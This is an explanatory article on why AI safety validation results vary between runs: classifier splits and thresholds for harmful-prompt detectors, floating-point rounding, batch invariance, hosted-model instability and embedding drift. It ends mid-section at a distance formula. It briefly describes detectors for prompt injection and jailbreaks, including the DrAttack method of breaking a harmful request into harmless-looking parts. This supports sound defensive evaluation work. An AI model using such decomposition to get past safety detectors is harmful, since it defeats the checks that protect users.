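# Non-determinism in neural-network safety validation: inference, embeddings, data splits and thresholds

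## What a safety validation pipeline does and where its results can vary

Safety validation is how developers and outside evaluators test whether an AI system behaves safely enough to use. The system may be a language model or a detector, a smaller program that scores each message before it reaches a language model and flags those that look like attempts to obtain something harmful. In both cases the test is a pipeline, a series of computing steps that starts with example prompts and ends with one or two rates, such as the share of harmful prompts that the detector flagged. A developer may use those rates to decide whether to release a model.

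A second run on the same material often gives different rates. This non-determinism, in which the same stated inputs and settings give different outputs on different runs, makes small differences hard to interpret. If a detector flags two percentage points more attacks after an update, the update may have helped, or the rate may have risen only because results vary between runs. Consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation were only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was open until the end of March 2026.

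### Building a detector

In an invented example, a team has 5,000 labelled prompts, 4,000 benign and 1,000 harmful, and wants a detector that catches as many harmful prompts as possible while flagging only 1% of the benign ones.

The team first turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this step in a detector of the same design. Software cuts the prompt into n tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network computes a vector h for each token. The embedding is a list of 384 numbers, obtained by taking the average of these vectors, e = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n, and dividing it by its length so that every embedding has length one. Prompts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and a simple classifier can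 use this similarity.

The next step is the split, which divides the labelled data into three sets. The team splits the data 60/20/20 within each class, so that one prompt in five is harmful in every set.

| Set | Benign | Harmful | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 | fit the classifier |
| Calibration | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | choose the threshold |
| Test | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | measure the finished detector |

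The sets have to stay apart because a classifier or threshold that suits one batch of prompts will look better on that batch than on new ones. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) studied detectors for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input). It fitted its calibration settings on two separate splits of 2,000 and 1,000 examples, then froze every threshold meant for deployment before running the final test on 41,981 attacks and 5,630 benign inputs.

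The classifier in the invented case is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a raw score z, and converts z into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training finds the weights and the constant that make p high for the 600 harmful training prompts and low for the 2,400 benign ones.

To turn a probability into a decision, the team needs a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input as unsafe. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold using the false positive rate, the share of benign inputs that a detector flags. If α is the rate that the developer will accept, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of the benign calibration prompts. With α at 1% and 800 benign prompts, the team sets the threshold so that eight of them score above it. The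 team does not use the 200 harmful calibration prompts to set the threshold, but they give an early estimate of how many attacks the detector will catch.

*PromptShield* (2025) argues for starting from the false alarm rate when setting a threshold, because most inputs to a deployed system are benign and attacks are very rare. If one message in a thousand is an attack, a 1% false positive rate means about ten false alarms for every attack. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Ahmed and colleagues used 0.25 as their default, but had to lower it to 0.03 to best detect DrAttack, a family of attacks that break a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

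Finally, the team runs the frozen detector on the test set and reports the false positive rate on the 800 benign prompts and recall, the share of the 200 harmful prompts that the detector flags. Each flagged benign prompt adds 0.125 percentage points to the false positive rate, and each flagged harmful prompt adds 0.5 points to recall. The false positive rate on the test set may not be 1%, because eight particular calibration prompts determined the threshold.

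### Testing a model

The other common pipeline involves no training. An evaluator sends a set of prompts to a language model, collects the answers, has a second language model (the judge model) label each answer, for example as refusal or compliance, and reports the share with a given label. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments and their AI institutes, calls this procedure the evaluation protocol. It covers which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs. The guidance deals mainly with capability tests and does not cover red-teaming, but a refusal test has the same parts, and each can change the result.

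When queried, a language model generates its answer one token at a time. For each position in the answer, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where zᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer-service model chooses among four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.87 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 2 its probability is only 0.45, so the less likely tokens come up more often.

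The software may choose the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding or temperature 0. Otherwise it draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses the token whose share of that interval contains the number. It then appends the token to the text and computes the next set of logits from the longer text, so one different token can change everything after it. If an answer opens with an apology in one run and a numbered list of steps in another, the judge model will probably label the two differently. The judge model is also a language model and produces its labels by the same process.

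Suppose the judge model labels 80 of 400 answers as compliance. The evaluator reports 20% and should include a measure of uncertainty, such as the standard error. The standard error measures how far the average would typically move if the evaluator drew 400 new prompts from the same source. It is the standard deviation, which measures how far individual values typically lie from their average, divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If compliant answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The standard error is therefore 0.4/√400 = 0.02, or two percentage points.

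### Four kinds of variation

Some of the variation in these pipelines comes from deliberate random draws, such as those used to split the data and sample each token. Computers make these draws with a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is always the same for a given starting number, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model with the same weights, text, sampling code and generator state will produce the same sequence of tokens, provided that the underlying arithmetic also agrees. Safety researchers routinely use fixed seeds. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of what makes models refuse, gives each combination of prompt and experimental condition its own fixed seed, so that anyone with the same set-up can regenerate the answers. It also uses seed 42 for the split that yields the 1,353 evaluation prompts.

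A single seed can also control several random choices at once. Tehabsim and colleagues examined a jailbreak detector called MTK, in which one seed determines the reference prompts that the detector compares new inputs with, the attack prompts in the test, and the classifier's own random choices. They reran it with seeds 0 to 49, which measured the total variation but could not identify which of the three was responsible. To find that out, they had to redraw the reference prompts alone and keep the rest fixed.

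Rounding can also change results, and setting a seed does not control it. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) add very long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on factors such as how many other requests the server is handling in the same batch. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can matter when two tokens are nearly tied for first place or a prompt's score is very close to the threshold. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, but its output can still vary because of rounding. According to Hydari and Iqbal, customers of a hosted model usually cannot remove this variation, while people who run the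 model on their own machines can control part of it.

Results can also vary because of unrecorded changes to a pipeline's configuration, which is everything other than the inputs that can change an output: weights, software versions, numerical precision, batch settings and GPU model. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) built a pipeline that judges whether documents meet regulatory requirements, and stored a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact bytes) at every stage. Moving the pipeline from one GPU model to another, with the same software and settings, changed the embeddings of all 337 documents and the labels of 34 out of 776 assessments. Two machines with the new GPU model produced identical results, so the difference was systematic, but someone who had not recorded the GPU model could mistake it for noise.

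Hosted models make such records hard to keep. Suzuki also sent 70 prompts to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash five times on each of two days, through two of Google's services. No prompt's label changed within a day. Between the two days, the label changed for one prompt on one service and for two on the other, although the model name stayed the same. He tested the services from outside and does not attribute the changes to a cause. An unannounced change by the provider would produce this pattern, but the data cannot confirm that one occurred.

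The remaining source of variation is the choice of examples. Suppose the team with 5,000 prompts has fixed every seed, made the arithmetic identical from run to run, and frozen the configuration. The detector now gives exactly the same recall on every run. But the 5,000 prompts are a small sample of what people might write. A colleague who collected another 5,000 in the same way would get different classifier weights, a different set of eight benign prompts above the threshold, and a different test set. Her recall would therefore differ too, even if her pipeline were just as deterministic.

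NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error above is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. If a system is fully deterministic and the prompts and labels are fixed, its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty from reruns. Its generalized accuracy still has the same standard error, because running the same 400 prompts a thousand times gives no information about other prompts. A developer who wants to know how a detector will behave in use is almost always asking about generalized accuracy.

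Reusing a split's seed reproduces the split, so the seed belongs with the deliberate draws, but the choice of seed also determines which examples train the detector and which test it. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a logistic regression on vectors from a fixed public embedding model. They split a pool of 992 prompts with three fixed seeds, keeping set sizes and class proportions constant. Recall at a 1% false positive rate averaged 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across the splits. Three splits give only a rough standard deviation, and each test set held only 40 benign prompts. Because 1% of 40 is less than one prompt, recall depended largely on the one or two highest-scoring benign prompts. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above benign prompts over all thresholds, varied much less,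 averaging 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and correctness

Repeatability is agreement between runs under the same configuration, while reproducibility is agreement after a configuration change that ought not to matter, such as another GPU model or a newer software library. Many computer scientists also call an identical rerun reproducible, so a claim of reproducibility means little until its author lists what changed between the runs. Suzuki's pipeline was repeatable, returning identical bytes at every stage after interruptions, when the documents were reordered, and on a later day. It did not pass the harder test of a new GPU model. Nobody outside his company has yet repeated the work.

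Neither property is the same as correctness. A detector that misses the same attack on every run is perfectly repeatable, and Suzuki states that he did not measure how often his pipeline's assessments were right. A judge model's labels can also be consistent but wrong, so NAAIMES asks evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Tehabsim and colleagues did a similar check by hand on labels from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two public benchmarks of harmful requests. The labels did not reliably show whether an answer gave usable help with something harmful, so the team counted the attack prompts that a detector caught and made no claim about how much harm it had prevented.

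## Why the same model gives different outputs to the same input

Even with greedy decoding, the same prompt often gives different text on different runs. The main cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. That order can depend on which other requests the server is handling at the same time.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractions in floating-point formats, which are a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. Developers commonly run language models in BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. FP16 also uses 16 bits but gives more of them to the mantissa, and FP32 uses 32 bits.

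| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 | Stored value of 1.00012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1 |

BF16 gives up digits in exchange for range. It can hold numbers as large as FP32 can, while FP16 stops at 65,504.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1, whose result in BF16 depends on the order of addition. The smallest BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, so any result between the two rounds to the nearer one, and the halfway point is about 1.0039. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32 both orders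 give the same answer for these numbers, but other sums still depend on the order.

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c), and there are many chances for this to happen in a long sum. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, demonstrates the effect with four numbers ranging from 1 down to a ten-billionth, together with their negatives, so that the exact total is zero. Adding the eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. All of them were within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero, but a language model performs billions of additions for every token.

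### Random thread order or changing batches

Rounding explains why a different order gives a different result, but not why the order would change between two runs of the same program.

The usual explanation is parallel computing. A GPU divides a sum among many cores that work at the same time. Some programs combine the results with an atomic add, an instruction that guarantees that every core's result is included in the total but adds them in whatever order the cores finish, which can differ from run to run. Yuan and colleagues write that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same account.

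Thinking Machines tested this idea by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. Each matrix had 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns of BF16 numbers, so every multiplication involved a huge number of parallel additions. All 1,000 results were identical to the last bit. A language model's forward pass turns a text into the logits for its next token. The results matched because the kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU) in this pass usually contain no atomic adds. There are often enough sums to give each core a whole one to compute. When there are not, a kernel can split a sum of 100 numbers into five groups of 20 and add the five subtotals in a fixed order.

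In a second test, Thinking Machines traced the variation to the number of rows the GPU processes together. They multiplied a matrix with 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplied only the first row by the same matrix. Mathematically, each row of the result depends on only one row of the input, so the first row should have come out the same both times. The two versions differed by as much as 1,669, partly because individual products in these sums were as large as a million. Repeating the script gives exactly the same discrepancy, so each calculation is repeatable when the number of rows stays the same. The kernel lacks batch invariance, the property that an input's output does not depend on which or how many other inputs are processed with it.

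This is enough to make a hosted model look random. A server batches together requests that arrive at about the same time. If the same set of requests arrived again in the same way, the server would return the same answers. But the batch size changes with the load from other customers, which a customer can't see or control, so the same request can get different answers. Thinking Machines expects the same problem on servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips.

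Suzuki later tested this directly on his own server. He sent 70 document-assessment prompts five times each, from eight senders at once, to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. With batch-invariant kernels on, all 350 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those he got by sending the prompts one at a time. With those kernels off and everything else unchanged, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the final label on five. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, no outputs varied with the kernels on, but outputs varied on 50 of 57 prompts with them off. Turning on the batch-invariant mode replaces several kernels at once, so this test alone could not rule out random thread order in one of them. Together with the 1,000 identical multiplications, though, it makes changing batches a much better explanation than random thread order for varying outputs in ordinary inference.

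Random thread order still matters in training. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, commonly uses a version of the attention operation that relies on atomic adds. An alternative avoids them but needs 40% more arithmetic. PyTorch's scatter_add, which adds values to chosen positions in an array, also uses atomic adds. Fine-tuning a network twice from the same seed can therefore produce different weights, even if each finished network gives repeatable answers for a fixed batch.

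### How batch size gets into the sums

Many steps in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, work on each number separately, so other requests in the batch don't affect them. Batch size can affect the results of the three operations that add up many numbers: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm is the simplest example. It divides the numbers in a token's vector by their root mean square, √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d), to keep them at a steady scale, and then multiplies them by learned weights. If the batch contains plenty of tokens, the kernel gives each core a whole vector, and the core adds up the d squares in one order. If there are fewer tokens than cores, some cores would be idle, so an efficient kernel may split one vector's squares among several cores and add the subtotals. This adds the same squares in a different order.

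Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic. The kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile, with all its sums, to one core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so the kernel can create more work by splitting each sum in two (split-K). The hardware instruction may also change. An instruction built for 256 rows leaves most of its capacity unused on a batch of 32, so software switches to a smaller one, which may add numbers in a different order internally. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use these instructions at all. With a method called stream-K, even a row's position within the batch can affect the result.

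Attention is harder to stabilise because it also adds along the length of the text. For each new token, the model takes a weighted sum over all the tokens that came before, and it stores its earlier work on those tokens in the KV cache. Thinking Machines gives an example with a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks. The different block boundaries change the order of addition, even though the text is the same.

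When generating an answer, the model processes only one new token per request at each step, which leaves little work to divide among the cores. Kernels therefore split the earlier text into pieces that the cores can process in parallel. A sum over 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 when the server has few requests, and into fewer, larger pieces when other requests are keeping the cores busy.

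Servers also divide long prompts into chunks during prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt before writing anything. This lets several requests share one step. Suzuki found that chunking could make outputs vary again, even with batch-invariant kernels switched on. He cut the number of tokens his server could process in one step from 16,600 to 4,096. With one assessment at a time, all 776 outputs stayed the same. With eight at a time, 114 outputs and six final labels changed in one run, and 122 outputs and eight labels changed in another. The two runs differed from each other on 143 outputs, although their settings were identical. The smaller limit mattered only when several prompts shared a step, because the way the server divided each prompt then depended on which others were present.

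### From a small shift to a different text

All these reorderings cause small errors in the logits, most of them harmless. Fu and colleagues measured these errors in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each running in BF16 on a single GPU. They put a test question in a batch with one, three, seven or fifteen others, drawn at random from a large set of exam questions, and repeated each test 50 times. They then compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every position, stopping where the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities changed by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% changed by as much as 5%. Most of the stable probabilities belonged to tokens that had almost no chance of being selected. The changes were concentrated in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

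The formula that turns logits into probabilities explains this pattern. If only two tokens are in contention, the probability of the leading one is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between their logits. If rounding widens the gap by 0.1, a token at 50% moves to 52.5%, but one at 99% moves only to 99.1%. The logits moved by similar amounts at every level of probability, so the risk of a different output is greatest where two continuations are almost equally likely.

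Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two BF16 runs diverged. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A single rounding step can produce this change. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is exactly the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, moving one of them a single BF16 value closer to the other would have created a tie.

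Once rounding errors change one token, the two runs continue different texts, and their later differences come from the meaning of those texts rather than from rounding. In a safety test, that token may be the first word of a refusal in one run and of an answer in the other.

In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. The remaining variety came from later near-ties. When the company repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the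 same. The test used one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 doesn't show how often answers to other prompts vary.

Longer answers have more chances to diverge. To simplify, suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being swapped. A 100-token answer would diverge about 1% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about 63% of the time. This matters most for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities moved by similar amounts in all the models they tested, including four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They conclude that some models give steadier answers because they have fewer near-ties or write shorter texts, and suggest that an evaluator could estimate a model's sensitivity from the probabilities in a single run.

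### Changes of hardware and precision

Yuan and colleagues measured what this does to a benchmark score. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, one for each combination of GPU model (NVIDIA L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the tests in each number format. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

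| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the benchmark has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. The length of the model's AIME'24 answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's score varied by about one point, as gains on some problems cancelled losses on others. Even so, more than 90% of its MATH500 answers in BF16 diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2%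 in FP32. Computing in FP32 therefore comes close to removing the problem, but it takes more memory and time.

Sampling at a higher temperature does not remove the effect. Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged their accuracy over repeated runs. Across six BF16 configurations, the average AIME'24 score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. The advantage of FP32 was less clear here. With 64 runs, its standard deviation was 0.7 points, larger than that of BF16, which the researchers attributed to the small number of problems.

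The effects of GPU count, GPU model and batch size are harder to separate. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two. This makes sense because splitting a model across more GPUs means adding together more partial results. The probabilities also varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S.

Studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Yuan and colleagues found that smaller batches gave less stable probabilities, whereas Fu and colleagues found the opposite on every GPU they tried. The two groups measured different things. Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs at a fixed batch size, while Fu and colleagues used one GPU and changed the other questions in the batch. Larger batches leave more room for those questions to vary in length, which changes how many tokens the GPU processes together. Both groups offer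 only tentative explanations, so an evaluator cannot assume that either large or small batches are safer.

Suzuki's change of GPU from an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 to an H100 shows the hardware's effect more clearly. Some of his 776 assessments received different prompts after the change, because his pipeline finds relevant passages using embeddings, which had also changed. In 650 cases the prompt was identical byte for byte, yet the label changed in 30 of them (4.6%). Only the language model's own arithmetic could have caused those 30 changes.

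Expert routing may be another source of variation. Many large models are mixtures of experts. At certain layers, a router scores a set of smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Rounding could change the choice between two experts with nearly equal scores. If each expert accepts a limited number of tokens, other customers' tokens could also fill the places on a busy server and change the choice, even without rounding. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) lists routing as one of several competing hypotheses for variation at temperature 0. Oswald, Pérignon and colleagues count it as a cause, as do Hydari and Iqbal, who don't measure its effect. But in the Feynman test, the 1,000 answers from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture of experts, were identical once the kernels were batch-invariant, so routing need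 not add variation of its own. It could still do so in a commercial service that limits the load on each expert.

### Hosted models

Studies of hosted models can measure the variation but rarely explain it, because customers see only the answers.

Rover, Siqueira and colleagues made 4,104 controlled runs with eight models and five API providers for *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026). The models summarised scientific abstracts or extracted facts from them, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed wherever the provider accepted one. Hosted models reproduced their own output exactly only 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on local machines. Suzuki points out that the 22.1% is an average of only the two hosted models that performed every task, and results for individual services differed widely. When extracting facts, DeepSeek Chat reproduced its output exactly 80% of the time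 and GPT-4 44%. The rate for Perplexity's Sonar was 10% at best, but it searches the live web, so its input could change between runs. The meaning of the answers usually stayed close even when the wording changed, and an exact match is a stricter test than most safety evaluations need.

Suzuki's first experiment is closer to a safety test because each answer ends in a label. He tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through its developer's own service and through a cloud platform, for a total of 14 deployments. Each deployment received the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days. Each prompt was built from public documents about blood glucose meters and asked whether they met a requirement. The possible labels were "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". He requested a temperature of 0 and a seed of 0 wherever the service accepted them.

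No deployment returned identical text for every prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label. Ten of those changed a label within a single day, while the other two, the Gemini 3.8 Flash deployments, changed labels only between days. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, whose label changed during the first day.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Developer's service | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|
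| GPT-6 Luna | rejected | 14 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | rejected | 13 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | rejected | 11 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | rejected | 6 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | accepted | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | accepted but ignored | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | accepted but ignored | 0 | 0 |

A zero in this table does not rule out unstable labels. If a prompt's label had a 45% chance of changing on each run, all five runs would still agree about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The cited passages can also change when the label does not. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its label on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23.

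Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0. Eight of the 14 deployments rejected the setting and used their default sampling, while Google's documentation states that these Gemini models ignore it. Such restrictions have become common with newer models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) could not set a temperature for GPT-5, and *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) had to run GPT-5 mini at 1.0, the lowest value that OpenAI accepted for it. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) reports that the online service for DeepSeek R1 ignored the setting.

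Without greedy decoding, a customer cannot tell whether an answer changed because the service drew a different random number or because a different batch slightly changed the logits through rounding. A seed would resolve this only if the service accepted it, applied it consistently and did identical arithmetic each time. Anthropic's service has no seed setting, and OpenAI describes its own as giving "mostly deterministic" output. The temperature setting is also a poor guide to stability. In the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored it and changed no labels within a day, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it and still changed four.

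If Anthropic and Amazon apply temperature 0 as documented, sampling is unlikely to explain why Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs vary. The way each company runs the model is a more likely cause. With the same model version and settings, the full text varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on only 2 through Amazon's, a gap far too large to be chance. The label varied on four prompts through Anthropic's service and none through Amazon's, which could easily be chance.

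To check whether hidden reasoning was another cause, Suzuki repeated the test at the lowest reasoning setting on the eight deployments that let customers reduce it. A long chain of reasoning gives near-ties more chances to occur, but the number of prompts with changing labels rose in seven of the eight deployments, including from 14 to 42 for GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service. Reasoning may often bring different runs back to the same conclusion, but the experiment did not test why the number rose.

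Two runs can have nearly the same overall score even though the model passed and failed on different items, and an evaluator who compares only the totals can easily miss this. In one study, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs, and its success rate was close to 96% each time. However, the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

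## Generating embeddings: how far the vectors move and when it matters

The network that computes a detector's embeddings makes the same kinds of rounding errors as a language model. But the detector generates no text, so an error can't change one token and, through it, the tokens that follow. On an ordinary rerun, the embeddings usually change far too little to alter the detector's decision. Larger changes tend to come from changing the number format, the input or the model.

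### From text to vector

An embedding model computes a vector for each token in one forward pass, then pools these into a single vector and scales it to length one. Some models pool by averaging, while models that read strictly from left to right often keep only the last token's vector, because no other token's vector reflects the whole text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used last-token pooling for a toxicity detector.

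None of these steps draws a random number, so there is no temperature to set and a seed makes no difference. But any rounding error that survives to the last layer changes the embedding. Greedy decoding, by contrast, hides most rounding errors, because a slight change in the logits usually leaves the same token ranked first. A server that returns the same text every time may therefore still return slightly different embeddings.

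The network can also receive a different input without anyone noticing. Embedding models accept a limited number of tokens, and software usually cuts off the rest. Sahoo and colleagues set the limit at 256. A detector with that limit would miss a harmful request that starts at token 300, but one with a limit of 512 would process it. An extra space can also change the vector. In *Why `OpenAI Embedding` return different vectors for the same text input?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user added a single space after "hello", and the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was only 0.91, where 1 means that they point the same way. Some models also expect an instruction before the text. Suzuki's pipeline puts one before each search query, and leaving it out would change the query's vector.

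Padding can also change the input. To process texts of different lengths in one batch, software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. The model ignores the filler, but filler on the left pushes the real tokens to later positions. A 10-token text has positions 0 to 9 alone and positions 20 to 29 in a batch padded to 30 tokens. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured the effect in text classifiers, which also use a single forward pass. Changing the padded width changed the label in about one in five comparisons for classifiers built on GPT-2, which pads on the left and learns a separate vector for each position. It changed no labels for classifiers built on BERT, which pads on the right. Left padding was also harmless for Qwen3, which encodes positions differently.

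### Why some tests find no variation

Published tests of embedding models seem to contradict each other. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied systems that use embeddings to find passages for a language model to read. They used their test framework, ReproRAG, to run three embedding models in four number formats, each with the software's determinism settings on and off. In each of these eight configurations, they embedded the same texts five times, loading a fresh copy of the model each time. The vectors were identical across all five runs in every configuration.

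Suzuki got almost the opposite result with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Using a server without batch-invariant kernels, he embedded his 337 documents in one run by itself and then in two simultaneous runs. The vectors from the solitary run differed from those of the simultaneous runs for 332 to 336 documents. The two simultaneous runs produced identical vectors for only three documents. His move to a new GPU model, described earlier, also changed every document's vectors.

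| | Wang and colleagues | Suzuki, simultaneous runs | Suzuki, new GPU model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | same | same | same, except for ten scanned documents |
| Batches | probably the same | changed with the load | one text at a time |
| GPU model | same | same | changed |
| Vectors | identical | nearly all documents differed | all documents differed |

Batching probably explains the conflict. Wang and colleagues describe no competing traffic, so the GPU presumably processed the same batches in every run. In Suzuki's test, two runs shared a server, and the batches depended on which requests arrived together. As a control, he made two simultaneous runs on his own embedding server, which processes one text at a time with deterministic kernels, and the vectors were identical.

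*Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) tested kernels for running language models with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights. Two kernels gave the same text in all ten repetitions at a fixed batch size, but about 39% of outputs differed when the batch size changed. The output of a third kernel, which used atomic adds, varied even at a fixed batch size. Kasa and colleagues found that repeating the same batch reproduced a classifier's raw scores to the last bit on every system they tried. Changing only the batch's shape altered no labels in FP32, but in BF16 it moved the predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points.

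Results can vary even when the batch is identical. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that the default attention kernel on an NVIDIA H100 gave varying logits for the same prompt, even with one request at a time. In one case a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, a single step in BF16, and reversed the ranking of two tokens. The kernel came from cuDNN, the NVIDIA library whose determinism settings made no difference in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Their result therefore may not hold on another GPU or software version, and a team needs to repeat the test on its own system.

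Suzuki's count also exaggerates the problem because he treats a document as changed if any of its vectors differs by even one bit. The documents average about 15 chunks of text (4,977 in total), each with its own vector. If every chunk had an independent 30% chance of changing, a document with 15 chunks would stay the same only 0.5% of the time (0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.005). Suzuki notes that the new GPU model changed the vectors' low bits, but he doesn't report the distances between the old and new vectors.

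### How far the vectors move

For two vectors of length one, the distance d between them follows directly from their cosine similarity c:

d = √(2(1 − c))

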